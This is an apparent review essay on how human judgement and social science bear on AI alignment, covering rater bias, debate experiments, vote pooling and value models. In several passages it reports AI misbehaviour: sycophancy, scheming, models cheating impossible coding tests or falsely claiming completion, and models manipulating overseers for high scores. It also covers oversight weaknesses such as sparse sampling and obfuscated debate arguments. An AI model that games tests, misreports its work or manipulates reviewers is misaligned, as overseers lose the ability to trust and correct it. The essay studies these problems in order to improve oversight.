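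*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked what mistakes the AI safety community had made, and the answers included insularity and relying too much on theoretical arguments.

### Why computing fields might dominate

Many proposed causes of the skew towards computing explain only why safety research moved from universities to companies and non-profits, a move that also affected computer science departments. A cause can explain the skew only if it holds back psychologists or STS scholars more than computer scientists.

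**Recruitment and training.** The student in Ahmed and colleagues' example studies computer science. The "ML" in MATS's full name stands for machine learning, so a psychologist can tell roughly what to expect from the program. Similarly, the title of a post by Vael Gates suggests that social scientists interested in AI safety consider technical research, governance, support roles or community building "instead". Personal contacts also matter. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take someone he already knows.

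All this would favour people who already had ties to computing. But the forums also keep out some computer scientists. Membership of the AI Alignment Forum depends on earning the trust of existing members, and its moderators say that a job in alignment is not enough. These routes into the field are well described, but their effect on the mix of disciplines is a guess. MATS could test it by publishing its applicants' degrees and the acceptance rate for each.

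Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, a funder with ties to effective altruism, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to work on advanced AI. Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, so the outlet had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. The total does not show how much went to psychologists.

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers how a funder could best spend about $10 million over two years on research to reduce severe harm from AI. They listed 105 research areas, consulted roughly 15 specialists in ML and AI safety about the list, and invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew, but only 53 did. They left out sociotechnical research to keep the survey manageable, and said that later surveys could cover it.

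That was a reasonable decision for one survey. But the ranking could mislead a funder who treats it as covering the whole field, because the list had no place for work such as a study of how raters judge long answers. The ranking is also fragile. The top area, on how abilities emerge as models grow, got its perfect score for importance from only three people.

**Publication venues.** Many alignment researchers do not publish in conferences or journals. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, once listed the reasons they gave him, and Transformer repeats the list: they already work with everyone they want to talk to, they don't know how to write ML papers, and they are too busy. A psychologist who needs journal articles to keep her job would plausibly lose more by posting on a forum than a company engineer would, but nobody seems to have data on this.

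Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the journal issue containing Ahmed and colleagues' study, make a stronger claim. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes them as arguing that a small group of industrialists constrains the content of computer science publications. Testing this would require rejected papers, or at least their authors' accounts. Transformer quotes a former OpenAI employee who says that layers of policy, legal and communications staff reviewed papers there, and that this affected which projects people took on. His account concerns one company, and the review he describes would affect an ML paper with unwelcome findings as much as a sociological one.

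There is better evidence that technical researchers treat benchmarks as the standard of proof. In Bo and colleagues' survey, they valued human research less, as one would expect if they trust benchmark scores more. One interviewee complained of an "obsession with a single metric", and several technical researchers agreed that such scores often fail to capture what harm to a person means.

It is still unclear whether computer scientists use benchmarks because their field rewards them or whether people who like benchmarks become computer scientists. Either way, the habit can cause problems. Bo and colleagues give the example of explainable AI, where researchers built tools on the assumption that people make better decisions when a system explains itself. Later experiments found that explanations can lead people to rely on the system too much.

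**Models and computing power.** According to Transformer, training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips. Neither psychology nor computer science departments can afford that many, but most research on people does not need them. Batista and Griffiths, for example, ran their experiment on flattery with an ordinary commercial model.

To study how a company decided to launch a flattering chatbot, an STS scholar needs to sit in on its meetings. A company that lets outside engineers test its model can still refuse her this access. This is probably the most neglected part of the access problem, and there is little data on how often companies refuse.

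Transformer estimates that a computer science doctoral student earns roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. That gap is a good reason for a computer scientist to leave university, but it should tempt a psychologist just as much. Pay can therefore skew the field towards computing only if companies offer psychologists fewer or worse jobs, which brings the question back to hiring and those job advertisements.

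Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, told the publication Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Computer scientists avoid this delay by posting preprints. Psychologists can post preprints too, but they first have to get ethics approval, recruit participants and wait for their responses, and fieldwork may take a year.

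The UCL survey closed in July 2024. Its first report came out eight months later, and the paper with the full analysis of respondents' worries followed in March 2026, when their answers were more than a year and a half old.

Respondents to a survey by Bo and colleagues said the main obstacle to research with people was a lack of resources, especially time, money and access to participants. The two best-supported causes are therefore that such research is slow and expensive, and that many technical researchers doubt it is worth the effort. These causes probably reinforce each other, since few people will spend a year on evidence that their colleagues distrust.

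### Who should do the work

Suppose all these barriers disappeared. Researchers would still disagree about whether alignment *should* belong to computing.

A reader who replied to a blog post by the computer scientist Jessica Hullman described a hypothetical powerful AI system that nobody fully understands. One of its components has a goal that conflicts with human goals, and the system is clever enough to manipulate people to reach it. The reader could not see how a better user interface would help, and concluded that this is mostly a technical ML challenge. Raters cannot penalize a goal that never shows in the answers they read, so someone has to look inside the model or change its training.

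None of the surveys counts against this argument, because opinions cannot settle whether such a component will exist. They do suggest that a background in ML is not enough. Most of the experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* knew ML well but did not know basic alignment concepts. Half of the reader's scenario is also about people, since how easily a system can manipulate its overseers, and whether they would notice, depends partly on the overseers. O'Brien and colleagues' respondents ranked a research area that includes testing models for deception and persuasion third out of the 105, and measuring persuasion probably requires human participants.

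A second argument for keeping psychology out of alignment research is that it may mislead when the subject isn't human. People who lie usually have a motive, and we read motives into behaviour almost automatically, but an AI system may produce the same words for quite different reasons. Researchers quoted in Transformer fear that work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own ends, is repeating the mistakes of the people who tried to teach apes language fifty years ago. The ape researchers were hopeful and close-knit, and they saw more in the animals' behaviour than was there.

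This is a serious objection to giving a chatbot a personality test and taking the score at face value, but it doesn't apply to studying raters, users or developers, who are human. The warning about scheming was also aimed mainly at a small group of AI safety researchers. It draws on what went wrong in the study of animal behaviour, which is, if anything, a reason to have someone on the team who knows that history.

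Gilbert (2024) argues the opposite in *HCC Is All You Need*, which is about a page long. He says the kind of alignment universities and companies now work on is simply human-centered computing (HCC), a field that includes HCI. Its researchers have spent over 40 years asking whom a technology is for, how to find out what those people want, whether those wants change, and whether the result is good for them. Gilbert thinks calling this "alignment" invites people to reinvent existing work under new names.

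Partly as a joke about academic norms, Gilbert also writes the argument as an equation. Let *h* be something people want from an AI system, and let *L*(AI, *h*) be the loss, a number that is higher the worse the system serves that want. An aligned system is the one that makes the total loss as small as possible:

arg min ∫ *L*(AI, *h*) d*h*

He then states that every problem of this form belongs to HCC.

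The formula illustrates what each field would contribute. The user who asks for an opinion on her short story might want encouragement or an honest verdict. Suppose a kind answer has a loss of 0 if she wants encouragement and 10 if she wants honesty, while a frank answer has losses of 4 and 0. If both wants count equally, the totals are 10 for the kind answer and 4 for the frank one, so the frank answer is better. If encouragement counts three times as much, the totals are 10 and 12, so the kind answer is better. ML researchers are good at finding the minimum. Gilbert's field has more experience in working out which wants to list and how bad each failure is, but someone still has to choose the weights.

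Gilbert is right that HCC has worked on much of the problem, but calling all of it HCC goes too far, because finding the minimum for a large model is most of what ML researchers do. He also sets aside the alignment of artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that could match people across most tasks), so he and Hullman's reader are partly discussing different problems. Even if he were right about all of it, alignment would still belong to a computing field, though one that borrows from STS, communication and ethics.

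Hullman starts from a similar complaint, that ML researchers take on questions about people without drawing on the fields that study people. But she doesn't blame them. She thinks an ML researcher could probably answer a narrow question alone, such as how many pairs of answers to show a rater, and may do so faster than by searching the huge HCI literature. The most useful research may be outside HCI anyway, for instance in psychophysics, which studies how people judge stimuli such as lights and sounds. Psychophysicists have long estimated how often people press the wrong button by mistake and how one trial affects the next, both of which would matter for the rater with forty pairs to judge.

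Hullman thinks HCI has more to offer earlier, when a team is deciding what to build. She compares it to hiring a statistician, where the client wants a clever technique for the data he already has and the statistician tells him he should have collected different data. Few clients welcome this advice, and she sees little incentive for ML researchers to seek similar advice when their field is moving so fast.

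The evidence on speed and on technical researchers' attitudes supports her claim about incentives. Her claim that ML researchers can manage the narrow questions alone is less certain. Bo and colleagues found that experts disagree about which human methods produce valid evidence, largely because they don't know the methods well. Researchers who lack this knowledge may not notice that they have designed a poor experiment.

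Hullman advises HCI researchers to learn ML well enough to show what they can add, and to publish at ML venues, as she has done herself. This is probably good advice for one person's career, but it has a drawback as a plan for the field. A psychologist who spends five years becoming an ML researcher is not doing psychology in that time, and may come to prefer the quicker methods of her new colleagues. In Bo and colleagues' survey, the technical researchers collaborated less across disciplines, so they may have more room than the psychologists to increase their collaboration.

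## Experiments on human judgement in AI training and oversight

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell argued for research with human participants. They were writing from within ML, where researchers tend to value such research less, going by Bo and colleagues' survey. Their argument starts from the idea behind RLHF, that an AI system can learn what people want from their answers to a great many questions. If people always answered accurately, only the ML could go wrong, and more data would steadily improve it. But people make mistakes, and a model that learns to predict their answers learns those mistakes too. More data won't remove a mistake that most people make, so researchers need experiments to find out how people answer such questions.

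Irving and Askell give four reasons why an answer may be wrong. People have biases, such as favouring their own group. They may lack the necessary knowledge, as when a question about medical malpractice requires knowledge of both medicine and law. Some questions take more thinking than anyone can do, such as how to design the best transit system for a city. The right answer may also depend on the community. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, who decides how much to give back. Returning half may be the decent thing to do in one town but not in another, and a researcher can find out only by asking people there what a player *should* return, rather than what most players do return.

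Experimenters need a standard for the right answer before they can call an answer wrong. Irving and Askell suggest using the answer a person would give if she knew everything relevant, could think for as long as she liked, and had someone to point out her biases. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. They also quote an objection from Robert Sugden, who denies that each of us contains a perfectly rational being cut off from the world by a faulty psychological shell. If he is right, removing a person's errors may not lead to any single answer. Experimenters can't observe anyone's reflective equilibrium anyway, so the experiments Irving and Askell propose mostly use questions with known answers.

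People's judgements also depend on how the question is put. The tired rater who picked the kinder answer about the short story might have chosen differently if someone had first shown her the slow pages in the middle. Irving and Askell therefore wanted AI systems to supply arguments for people to consider when making their judgements.

### Debate and the judge's ability

In debate, two AI systems give rival answers to a question and take turns arguing. A human judge then reads the transcript and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each system only for winning, not for honesty itself. Proponents hope honesty will still win because each system has a strong incentive to expose the other's lies.

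In Irving and Askell's example, the judge asks where to go on vacation. One system says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the first has no answer, so Bali wins. The debate never covers the heat, the cost or the flight. But good debaters can foresee which arguments would succeed, so the Alaska side would have used a stronger objection if it had one. A short debate can therefore stand in for a huge number of arguments that the debaters never had to make.

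The judge must be able to follow an argument she couldn't have come up with and check a fact when someone shows her where to look, even if she knows nothing about passports beforehand. Debate should then take her further than her own knowledge would. But if she readily accepts misleading evidence that suits her opinions, the best way to win is to give her such evidence, and more skilled debaters will do this better.

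Irving and Askell conclude that debate works as an amplifier. They conjecture that it leads to true answers when the judge's ability is above some threshold and makes her errors worse when it is below. They call this only an intuition. There could be a very wide range of ability between these two outcomes, or the threshold could vary so much from question to question that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. They also didn't know whether most people are above or below the threshold.

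Irving and Askell hoped that some people would turn out to be "superjudges", unusually good at judging debates. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had found amateurs who forecast world events better than many professionals and kept it up for years, and even brief training improved ordinary forecasters for a year or two. Superjudges would be most useful on questions where nobody can check their verdicts, so it is important to know whether someone who judges debates well in one subject also does so in another. Expertise often doesn't carry over between subjects, but Irving and Askell thought that skill in weighing arguments might, and they left the question to experiments.

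### People in the place of the debaters

In 2019, AI systems could not debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people take their place. This resembles the "Wizard of Oz" method in human-computer interaction, in which a hidden person plays the machine, except that the debaters would not be hidden. With two human debaters and a human judge, the study becomes ordinary social science, which a psychologist can run without knowing any ML.

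A debate experiment is hard to design. The experimenter must know the true answer, but the judge must not, and the false answer has to be plausible. The debaters need to know more than the judge, but the judge must be able to check some of what they say. A coin toss that only the debaters saw would be a poor topic, for example, because the judge could check nothing. The debaters must also be skilled, because if honesty wins a debate between two random volunteers, the reason may only be that the dishonest debater had never practised.

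Irving and Askell tried two small versions themselves. In one, two debaters saw a picture of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see, and one told the truth about it while the other lied. They could draw rectangles on the judge's blank screen and say what was inside. At the end, each could reveal a single pixel, which was the only information guaranteed to be true. The honest debater usually won by narrowing the disagreement to smaller and smaller areas until one pixel settled it. But the judge could ruin the game by giving each debater fifteen seconds to list details, because people, perhaps unlike AI systems, find it hard to invent details quickly. A result like this may therefore be due more to people's difficulty with lying than to debate itself.

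The other version used questions from theoretical computer science and a judge with no training in it. The judge picked the dishonest debater because she had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater, who didn't know what she was thinking, never corrected her. This failure had little to do with bias or intelligence, and a theory of debate that treats the judge as someone who only reads and votes would not have predicted it. In a second debate, the judge could ask questions along the way.

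Both were informal trials, and a proper experiment needs many more debates. With two possible answers, a judge who guesses is right half the time. An experimenter needs just under 200 independent debates to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that judge from one who is right 60% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level. Showing that a new format raises accuracy from 60% to 70% takes about 360 debates in each format. Each debate requires two skilled people and a judge, which helps explain why the researchers surveyed by Bo and colleagues complained about time and money.

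*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how OpenAI tested the idea with debates between people. By 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano had found that dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language. For example, a debater might claim that a drug is safe. If her opponent brings up children, she says she meant adults, and if he brings up adults with heart disease instead, she says she meant healthy adults, so the judge thinks she can answer every objection.

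Barnes and Christiano's remedy was cross-examination, which relies on saving a copy of the debater as it was when it made the claim. The opponent can ask the copy whether "safe" includes children, and the copy has no information yet about which answer will help. Saving a copy is easy with software, but people can't be copied, so experiments with people can only approximate this. AISI notes that a later human experiment by Michael and colleagues (2023) did not use cross-examination, and would like someone to test whether the benefit of cross-examination holds up. It also recommends studies by Parrish and colleagues (2022) and Rahman and colleagues (2025) to newcomers.

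The OpenAI debates exposed a second winning strategy, the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that is very hard to find. If an argument has 200 steps, one of them false, and the honest debater has time to examine 20, he will find the false one only one time in ten. Otherwise he can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and a liar could say the same about a sound argument. This problem is more serious than ambiguity because even a cleverer judge can't evaluate a flaw the honest debater can't find. The threshold may therefore depend on the debaters' abilities as much as on the judge's.

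In 2025, theorists published a version called prover-estimator debate, in which debaters can avoid the problem under certain conditions. AISI describes it as untested with people. AISI also knew of no experiments on stability, meaning whether a small change in a debate, such as one reworded sentence, can reverse the verdict. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap because it could reuse old transcripts, and it wouldn't require knowing the right answer.

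### Five bottlenecks in human supervision

Debate mainly addresses the problem that AI systems may know more than their judges, which is the last of the five bottlenecks Voudouris and colleagues list. The evidence on the other four comes mostly from studies that were not about training AI.

Bias and context are the first bottleneck. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent around 5,000 resumes to real employers, under names that sounded either White or African American. With otherwise identical resumes, the name significantly changed the chance of a reply. An AI system trained on these employers' decisions would learn to take the name into account. Irving and Askell suggested adding a short debate to such a task, because an argument that rests on someone's name looks bad when stated explicitly. The comparison with the original study would be imperfect, since the judges, unlike the employers, would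 know they were in an experiment.

In their workshop proposal, Voudouris and colleagues mention several other distortions. An irrelevant third option can change which of two options people prefer, people's estimates can shift towards an arbitrary number, and people often stop searching once they find something good enough. All three could easily affect raters. For example, if a rater ranks a frank answer, a kind answer and a clumsy version of the kind answer, the clumsy one may make the kind one look better than it would if compared only with the frank one. Psychologists have documented such effects for decades but, as Voudouris and colleagues point out, have rarely studied them in people evaluating open-ended text, so we don't know how much they affect preference data.

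The evidence is more direct for flattery. Voudouris and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues (2023) for the observation that AI systems are often sycophantic. This doesn't show that raters caused the sycophancy, but in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, people rated the flattering model's answers higher in quality. Those people were discussing their own quarrels, however. A paid rater usually judges an answer to a stranger, whose feelings she has less reason to protect, so she may be less susceptible to flattery than the user. An experimenter could test this by showing all the raters the same pairs of answers and telling half of them to imagine that they wrote the account of the quarrel.

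The second item on the list is plural and contested values, which may lead raters to disagree even when they all judge carefully. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* argues that RLHF, crowdsourcing and training on written principles can all look democratic, but give people who reasonably disagree with the result no good reason to accept it. No experiment could refute this philosophical argument, but experiments could show how often raters disagree because their values differ.

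Preference data can't show whether raters disagree because some made a mistake or because they want different things. If six raters in ten prefer the kind answer, a Bradley-Terry reward model scores it about 0.4 points higher, whether the six made a mistake or they want encouragement while the other four want honesty. Mistakes call for better judging, while a real difference in wants calls for a chatbot that asks the user which answer she would prefer. To tell the cases apart, someone has to ask the raters why they chose as they did, or show them the argument for the other side and see who changes their mind.

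The third bottleneck is limited attention and throughput, which researchers were studying before modern AI. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves people with the job they do worst, monitoring. Psychologists later called people's habit of accepting a machine's recommendation instead of staying alert themselves "automation bias". The same thing now happens to people who use AI agents, which carry out long tasks and stop occasionally to ask for permission. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users click through so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they are approving.

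Even an alert reviewer can read only a small part of what an AI system produces. If she reads 2% of its outputs and notices four out of five faults in what she reads, she has a 1.6% chance of catching any particular fault. If a fault occurs a hundred times, she has about an 80% chance of catching it at least once, but she will almost certainly miss one that occurs only once. Checking a sample is therefore a reasonable way to find a chatbot's recurring faults, but a poor way to prevent a rare disaster.

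The fourth bottleneck, limited counterfactual reasoning, seems to have been studied least in connection with AI. A rater sees the model's advice and perhaps the outcome, but not what would have happened if the user had ignored the advice. Batista and Griffiths's number task is probably the closest experiment so far. To notice that the chatbot's examples were worthless, people had to ask whether it would have offered the same numbers if their guess had been wrong. Few seem to have done so, since people who used the unmodified model rarely found the rule.

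The debate experiments address the last bottleneck, verifying work beyond one's expertise. AISI also asks whether people can use cues that take less effort to check. A layperson who listens to two doctors often forms an opinion from how confident or precise they sound, and AISI asks whether AI systems give off similar signals. Relying on these signals is risky because a model that learns from ratings will learn to sound confident and precise if raters reward that, whether or not it is right.

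### Pooling the raters' votes

Developers might hope to overcome the weaknesses of individual raters by asking several raters about each pair. Irving and Askell mention Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about when this works.

Take three raters who judge independently, each of them right 70% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

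The majority vote of the three raters is right 78.4% of the time, more often than any one of them alone. They tend to make mistakes on different items, so when one is wrong, the other two are usually right.

Now give them pairs in which the worse answer flatters the user. All three have the same soft spot for kindness, and each now picks the better answer only 40% of the time:

0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352

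The majority is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than a single rater. Pooling judgements removes noise but amplifies bias, so a majority vote is more accurate than a single rater only when each rater is right more than 50% of the time. Irving and Askell conjectured the same pattern for debate, though the exact threshold is known only for voting.

Real preference data contains both kinds of pair. The table below is based on an assumed mix of 80% ordinary pairs and 20% pairs that contain flattery.

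| Raters per pair | Right on ordinary pairs | Right on flattering pairs | Right overall | Share of all errors that come from flattering pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70.0% | 40.0% | 64.0% | 33% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 35.2% | 69.8% | 43% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 51% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 24.7% | 78.7% | 71% |

Going from one rater to eleven raises overall accuracy from 64% to almost 79%, but makes the judgements on flattering pairs much worse. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy would miss this and conclude that eleven raters are well worth the money. One rater's errors are spread over all sorts of pairs, so the reward model can average many of them out, whereas most of the errors that remain with eleven raters favour the flattering answer. Training the reward model on the majority's verdicts instead of one rater's increases the lead it gives to the flattering answer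 from 0.4 points to 1.1.

These figures assume that raters judge each pair independently. If all eleven read the same misleading guideline or consult the same AI assistant, their votes are closer to one independent judgement than to eleven, and combining them helps less on ordinary pairs too.

AISI lists several ways to improve on a simple vote, including giving more weight to better raters. If one rater is right 80% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, a simple majority is right 74.4% of the time, so developers would do better to ignore the two weaker raters. To identify the better rater, they would have to test everyone on pairs with known answers. The test would have to include flattering pairs, or developers will pick people who are good at something other than judging such pairs.

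Another option is to weight each judgement by how sure the rater is. This should help with ordinary slips, because people often have some sense of when they are guessing. It may not help at all with flattery. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiment trusted the flattering model more, and a rater who likes an answer may well feel sure that it is good. Before building this weighting into training, researchers should measure whether confidence falls on the pairs of answers where raters share a bias.

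AISI also suggests letting raters talk before they decide, and cites evidence that discussion can greatly improve a group's accuracy. Irving and Askell mention an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which people who disagreed about how to label text discussed it and could change their answers, which improved the data. Discussion gives up the independence that makes voting work, but it lets a rater explain what the others have missed. If only one rater in eleven has noticed that the story's middle third drags, she will lose a vote, but in a discussion she can tell the others which pages to reread. Experiments would again have to test whether they would listen or talk her out of it. That probably depends on whether she can point to something they can check, as the debaters could with their pixel.

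It is unclear whether raters should be given more time, because slower raters produce less data. AISI cites work suggesting that people should decide quickly when a choice is very easy, or so hard that more thought is unlikely to help, and spend more time on the choices in between. Nobody seems to know yet whether raters do this.

### Whether AI will replace the raters

This work on human judges may not be worth the effort, because developers may soon not need them. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a second AI system compares the answers instead. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes a method in which people write a "constitution", a set of rules for good behaviour, and an AI evaluator uses it to judge the answers of the model in training. The evaluator doesn't get tired after forty pairs, costs less, and can take on more and harder tasks. Experiments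 have found that the method can work even when the evaluator and the model in training started out as the same system.

Alignment research itself may also be automated. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith points out that human researchers are slow and scarce, and that figuring out how to build superintelligence safely may take far more work than they can do in time. He thinks there is "a real shot" at automating the research safely. Some people in the field doubt that there is much left to do. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. If current methods are enough, as he expects, studies of raters have little to add.

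The objection is persuasive for routine comparisons. But an evaluator that applies written rules moves human judgement to an earlier point, because people have to write the rules and check whether the evaluator applies them as intended. An instruction in the constitution to favour "supportive" answers affects every pair the evaluator judges, while a human rater who prefers flattery spoils one pair at a time. Using eleven copies of the evaluator would not help much, since they are likely to make the same mistake.

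*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) answers the stronger version of the objection, in which AI takes over the research as well. It considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents gathers evidence on whether the next is safe, and argues that the plan could fail even if the agents are not secretly working against us.

Their reason is that much of alignment research is "fuzzy". Experts can reasonably disagree, for example, about whether a model that behaves honestly in 500 tests will also be honest when it runs a company's servers, and nobody can safely find out by trying. Whether a program runs, by contrast, is a crisp question, and experts will agree on the answer. People are reliable on some fuzzy tasks, such as saying whether a photograph shows a bus, but they make systematic errors on others, and Bowkis and colleagues think that alignment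 has many of these. They compare it with nineteenth-century physics, in which most scientists believed in the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light. Physicists corrected that mistake by running more experiments, but a company that wrongly concludes its model is safe may not get the chance to correct its mistake.

If people's approval is unreliable on such tasks, training an agent to win that approval will produce research that looks right to people, whether or not it is right. Bad research from a human scientist contains all kinds of errors, some easy to spot, but after enough training on reviewers' approval, an agent's remaining errors are mostly ones that reviewers miss. The flattering pairs in the table show the same effect on a small scale.

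The agents' results also have to be combined into an overall verdict. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next model isn't scheming, which all depend on the same assumption. To use invented numbers, suppose scheming initially seems as likely as not, and each paper halves the odds if its assumption holds. Ten independent papers bring the probability down to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, and the papers would then have come out the same way whether or not the model was scheming, the probability is about 9%. A thousand more papers with the same assumption would hardly lower it. People also make the mistake of counting such papers as independent evidence, but AI agents that share their training and much of their design are likely to share more assumptions than human research groups do, and they can produce papers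 much faster.

Some evidence from current models supports the worry. Bowkis and colleagues cite results from impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished the task in 29% of cases. Impossible tasks invite this behaviour, and reviewers can currently catch such lies fairly easily, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and has studied debate, is more alarmed. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents his view that training produces models that seek high scores and will increasingly cheat and manipulate people to get them. He says penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. If he is right, reviewers will find the errors harder to catch just as they come to depend more on the agents' work.

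*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* argues that the barriers to alignment research are structural. It disputes the assumption that only a lack of smarter AI holds this research back. Some forecasters rely on that assumption when they predict that most alignment research will happen within a critical period of six to twelve months.

A simpler reply is that AI systems can't be the final authority on what people want. *Human AI complementarity a goal for amplified oversight* makes this point and adds that people's values keep changing, so developers will have to keep consulting them in new situations. This is true, but it doesn't establish how many people developers must ask, or how often. A model that predicts people's answers well could greatly reduce the number.

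Bowkis and colleagues' argument is stronger because it applies even if there are no human raters. But it is an argument rather than an experiment, and it gives no figure for how often reviewers miss serious errors in AI-written research. It also isn't independent support for the older papers, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* and *AI alignment is a human problem*, because Geoffrey Irving co-wrote all three.

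Most judging will probably soon involve both a person and an AI assistant. AISI asks whether people ignore the assistant too often or follow it slavishly. Suppose an assistant is right on 90% of factual pairs but only 30% of pairs that involve praise, while a rater is right on 60% of the factual pairs and 70% of the praise pairs. With equal numbers of each, she will be right 60% of the time if she always follows the assistant and 65% if she never does. If she follows it on facts and trusts herself on praise, she will be right 80% of the time. The gain depends on her knowing when to defer, which psychologists can measure and perhaps teach.

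The experiments that Bowkis and colleagues propose are much like those of 2019, with people as judges, though people no longer need to stand in for the debaters. One proposal is to give non-experts a task that experts can check, and compare different kinds of help from AI. In another, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team tries to find them with its own AI assistance.

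## Models of human values from cognitive science

Experiments can show how often raters make mistakes, but to correct for them, a developer also needs a model of how people's choices relate to what they want. Most preference learning uses the same simple model.

### Choice with random errors

In the noisy-rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality, the probability that a person chooses option *a* is proportional to exp(β*U*(*a*)). Here *U*(*a*) is the option's utility, or how much the person wants it, and β measures how reliably they choose what they want more.

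Suppose a rater assigns a utility of 2 to the frank answer about the short story and 1 to the kind answer, and β is 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, she picks the frank answer with probability 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. If β were 0, she would pick at random, and if it were 3, she would pick the frank answer 95% of the time. For two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula behind the reward model, where a one-point gap also meant 73%.

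From a rater's choices, we can estimate only the product of β, which represents how carefully the rater chooses, and the gap in utility between the answers. A rater with a gap of 2 and a β of 1 picks the better answer 88% of the time, and so does a rater with a gap of 1 and a β of 2. We therefore can't tell from the choices alone whether a rater cares more about the difference or chooses more carefully.

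The model assumes that people can compare any two options, that their errors are random, and that they make fewer errors when more is at stake. It also assumes that adding a third option never changes the ratio between the chances of choosing the first two, though the clumsy answer in the earlier ranking example might well change it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept that the model is useful and has respectable justifications. For example, it describes someone who has to spend energy to find out which option is best. But they think it can't account for the systematic ways people depart from their best choice.

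Some people may decide by rules instead of weighing their options. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning*, report that researchers often fit people's choices with a weighted sum without testing whether people decide that way. In interviews, many people described rules with thresholds. For example, a rater might reject any answer that contains a falsehood and then choose the kindest of the rest. With a weighted sum, enough kindness could make up for the falsehood. The criticism applies mainly to small, transparent models of decisions such as who should get a scarce resource. A chatbot's reward model is a large neural network and could learn a threshold if the preference data contained enough pairs that showed it.

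### Errors that follow a pattern

People often value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, and the drop is steepest at the start. Psychologists describe this with hyperbolic discounting, *V* = *r*/(1 + *kD*), where *V* is the reward's value to the person now, *r* is the size of the reward, *D* is the delay in days and *k* is the person's impatience.

Suppose a person with *k* = 1 can have 5 now or 10 in four days. She values them at 5/(1 + 0) = 5 and 10/(1 + 4) = 2, so she takes the 5. Five days earlier, when the same rewards were five and nine days away, she valued them at 5/(1 + 5) = 0.83 and 10/(1 + 9) = 1.0, so she planned to wait for the 10.

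An algorithm that infers what people want from what they do might assume that a person's preferences are consistent over time. That means assuming exponential discounting, in which every day of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), no other form of discounting is consistent. Suppose a person would take 5 now over 10 in four days, but would plan to wait for the 10 if the same choice were still some time away. The first choice requires a daily factor below 0.84 and the second requires one above 0.84, so no single factor fits both.

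If the data contain only her final choices, the learner will infer a discount factor below 0.84 and estimate that she values 10 in thirty days at no more than 0.06, when she actually values it at 0.32. If the data also include her plans, the learner has to treat either the plans or the choices as random errors.

More data of the same kind doesn't help. With β = 1, she takes the 5 about 95% of the time when it is available immediately. From a hundred such choices, the learner would infer with high confidence that she wants the 5, even though each time she had planned to wait.

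Something similar could happen with a flattering chatbot. A writer who asks about a story enjoys a kind answer immediately, but a frank one helps only weeks later, when the revised story finds a publisher. A developer who trains on thumbs-up clicks collects people's choices while the pleasant answer is in front of them.

### Inferring wants from mistakes

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that allows for mistakes caused by false beliefs or impatience. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards a person is pursuing from their behaviour. They modelled how someone with given wants, beliefs and impatience would act, then used Bayes' rule to find which combinations best explained the observed actions. Random noise was also a possible explanation.

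Their agents walk around a small grid looking for lunch. Alice takes the shortest path to a vegetarian cafe, which leads past a donut store, and she ends up eating donuts. The numbers above would explain this. Suppose a donut is worth 5 and the cafe's lunch 10, with the store five steps away and the cafe nine. She sets out for the cafe (1.0 against 0.83), but at the store's door she prefers the donut (5 against 2). Evans and colleagues call her "naive" because she doesn't foresee this. Beth, whom they call "sophisticated", has similar tastes but knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the store. With these numbers, the detour is worth it if it adds fewer than two steps.

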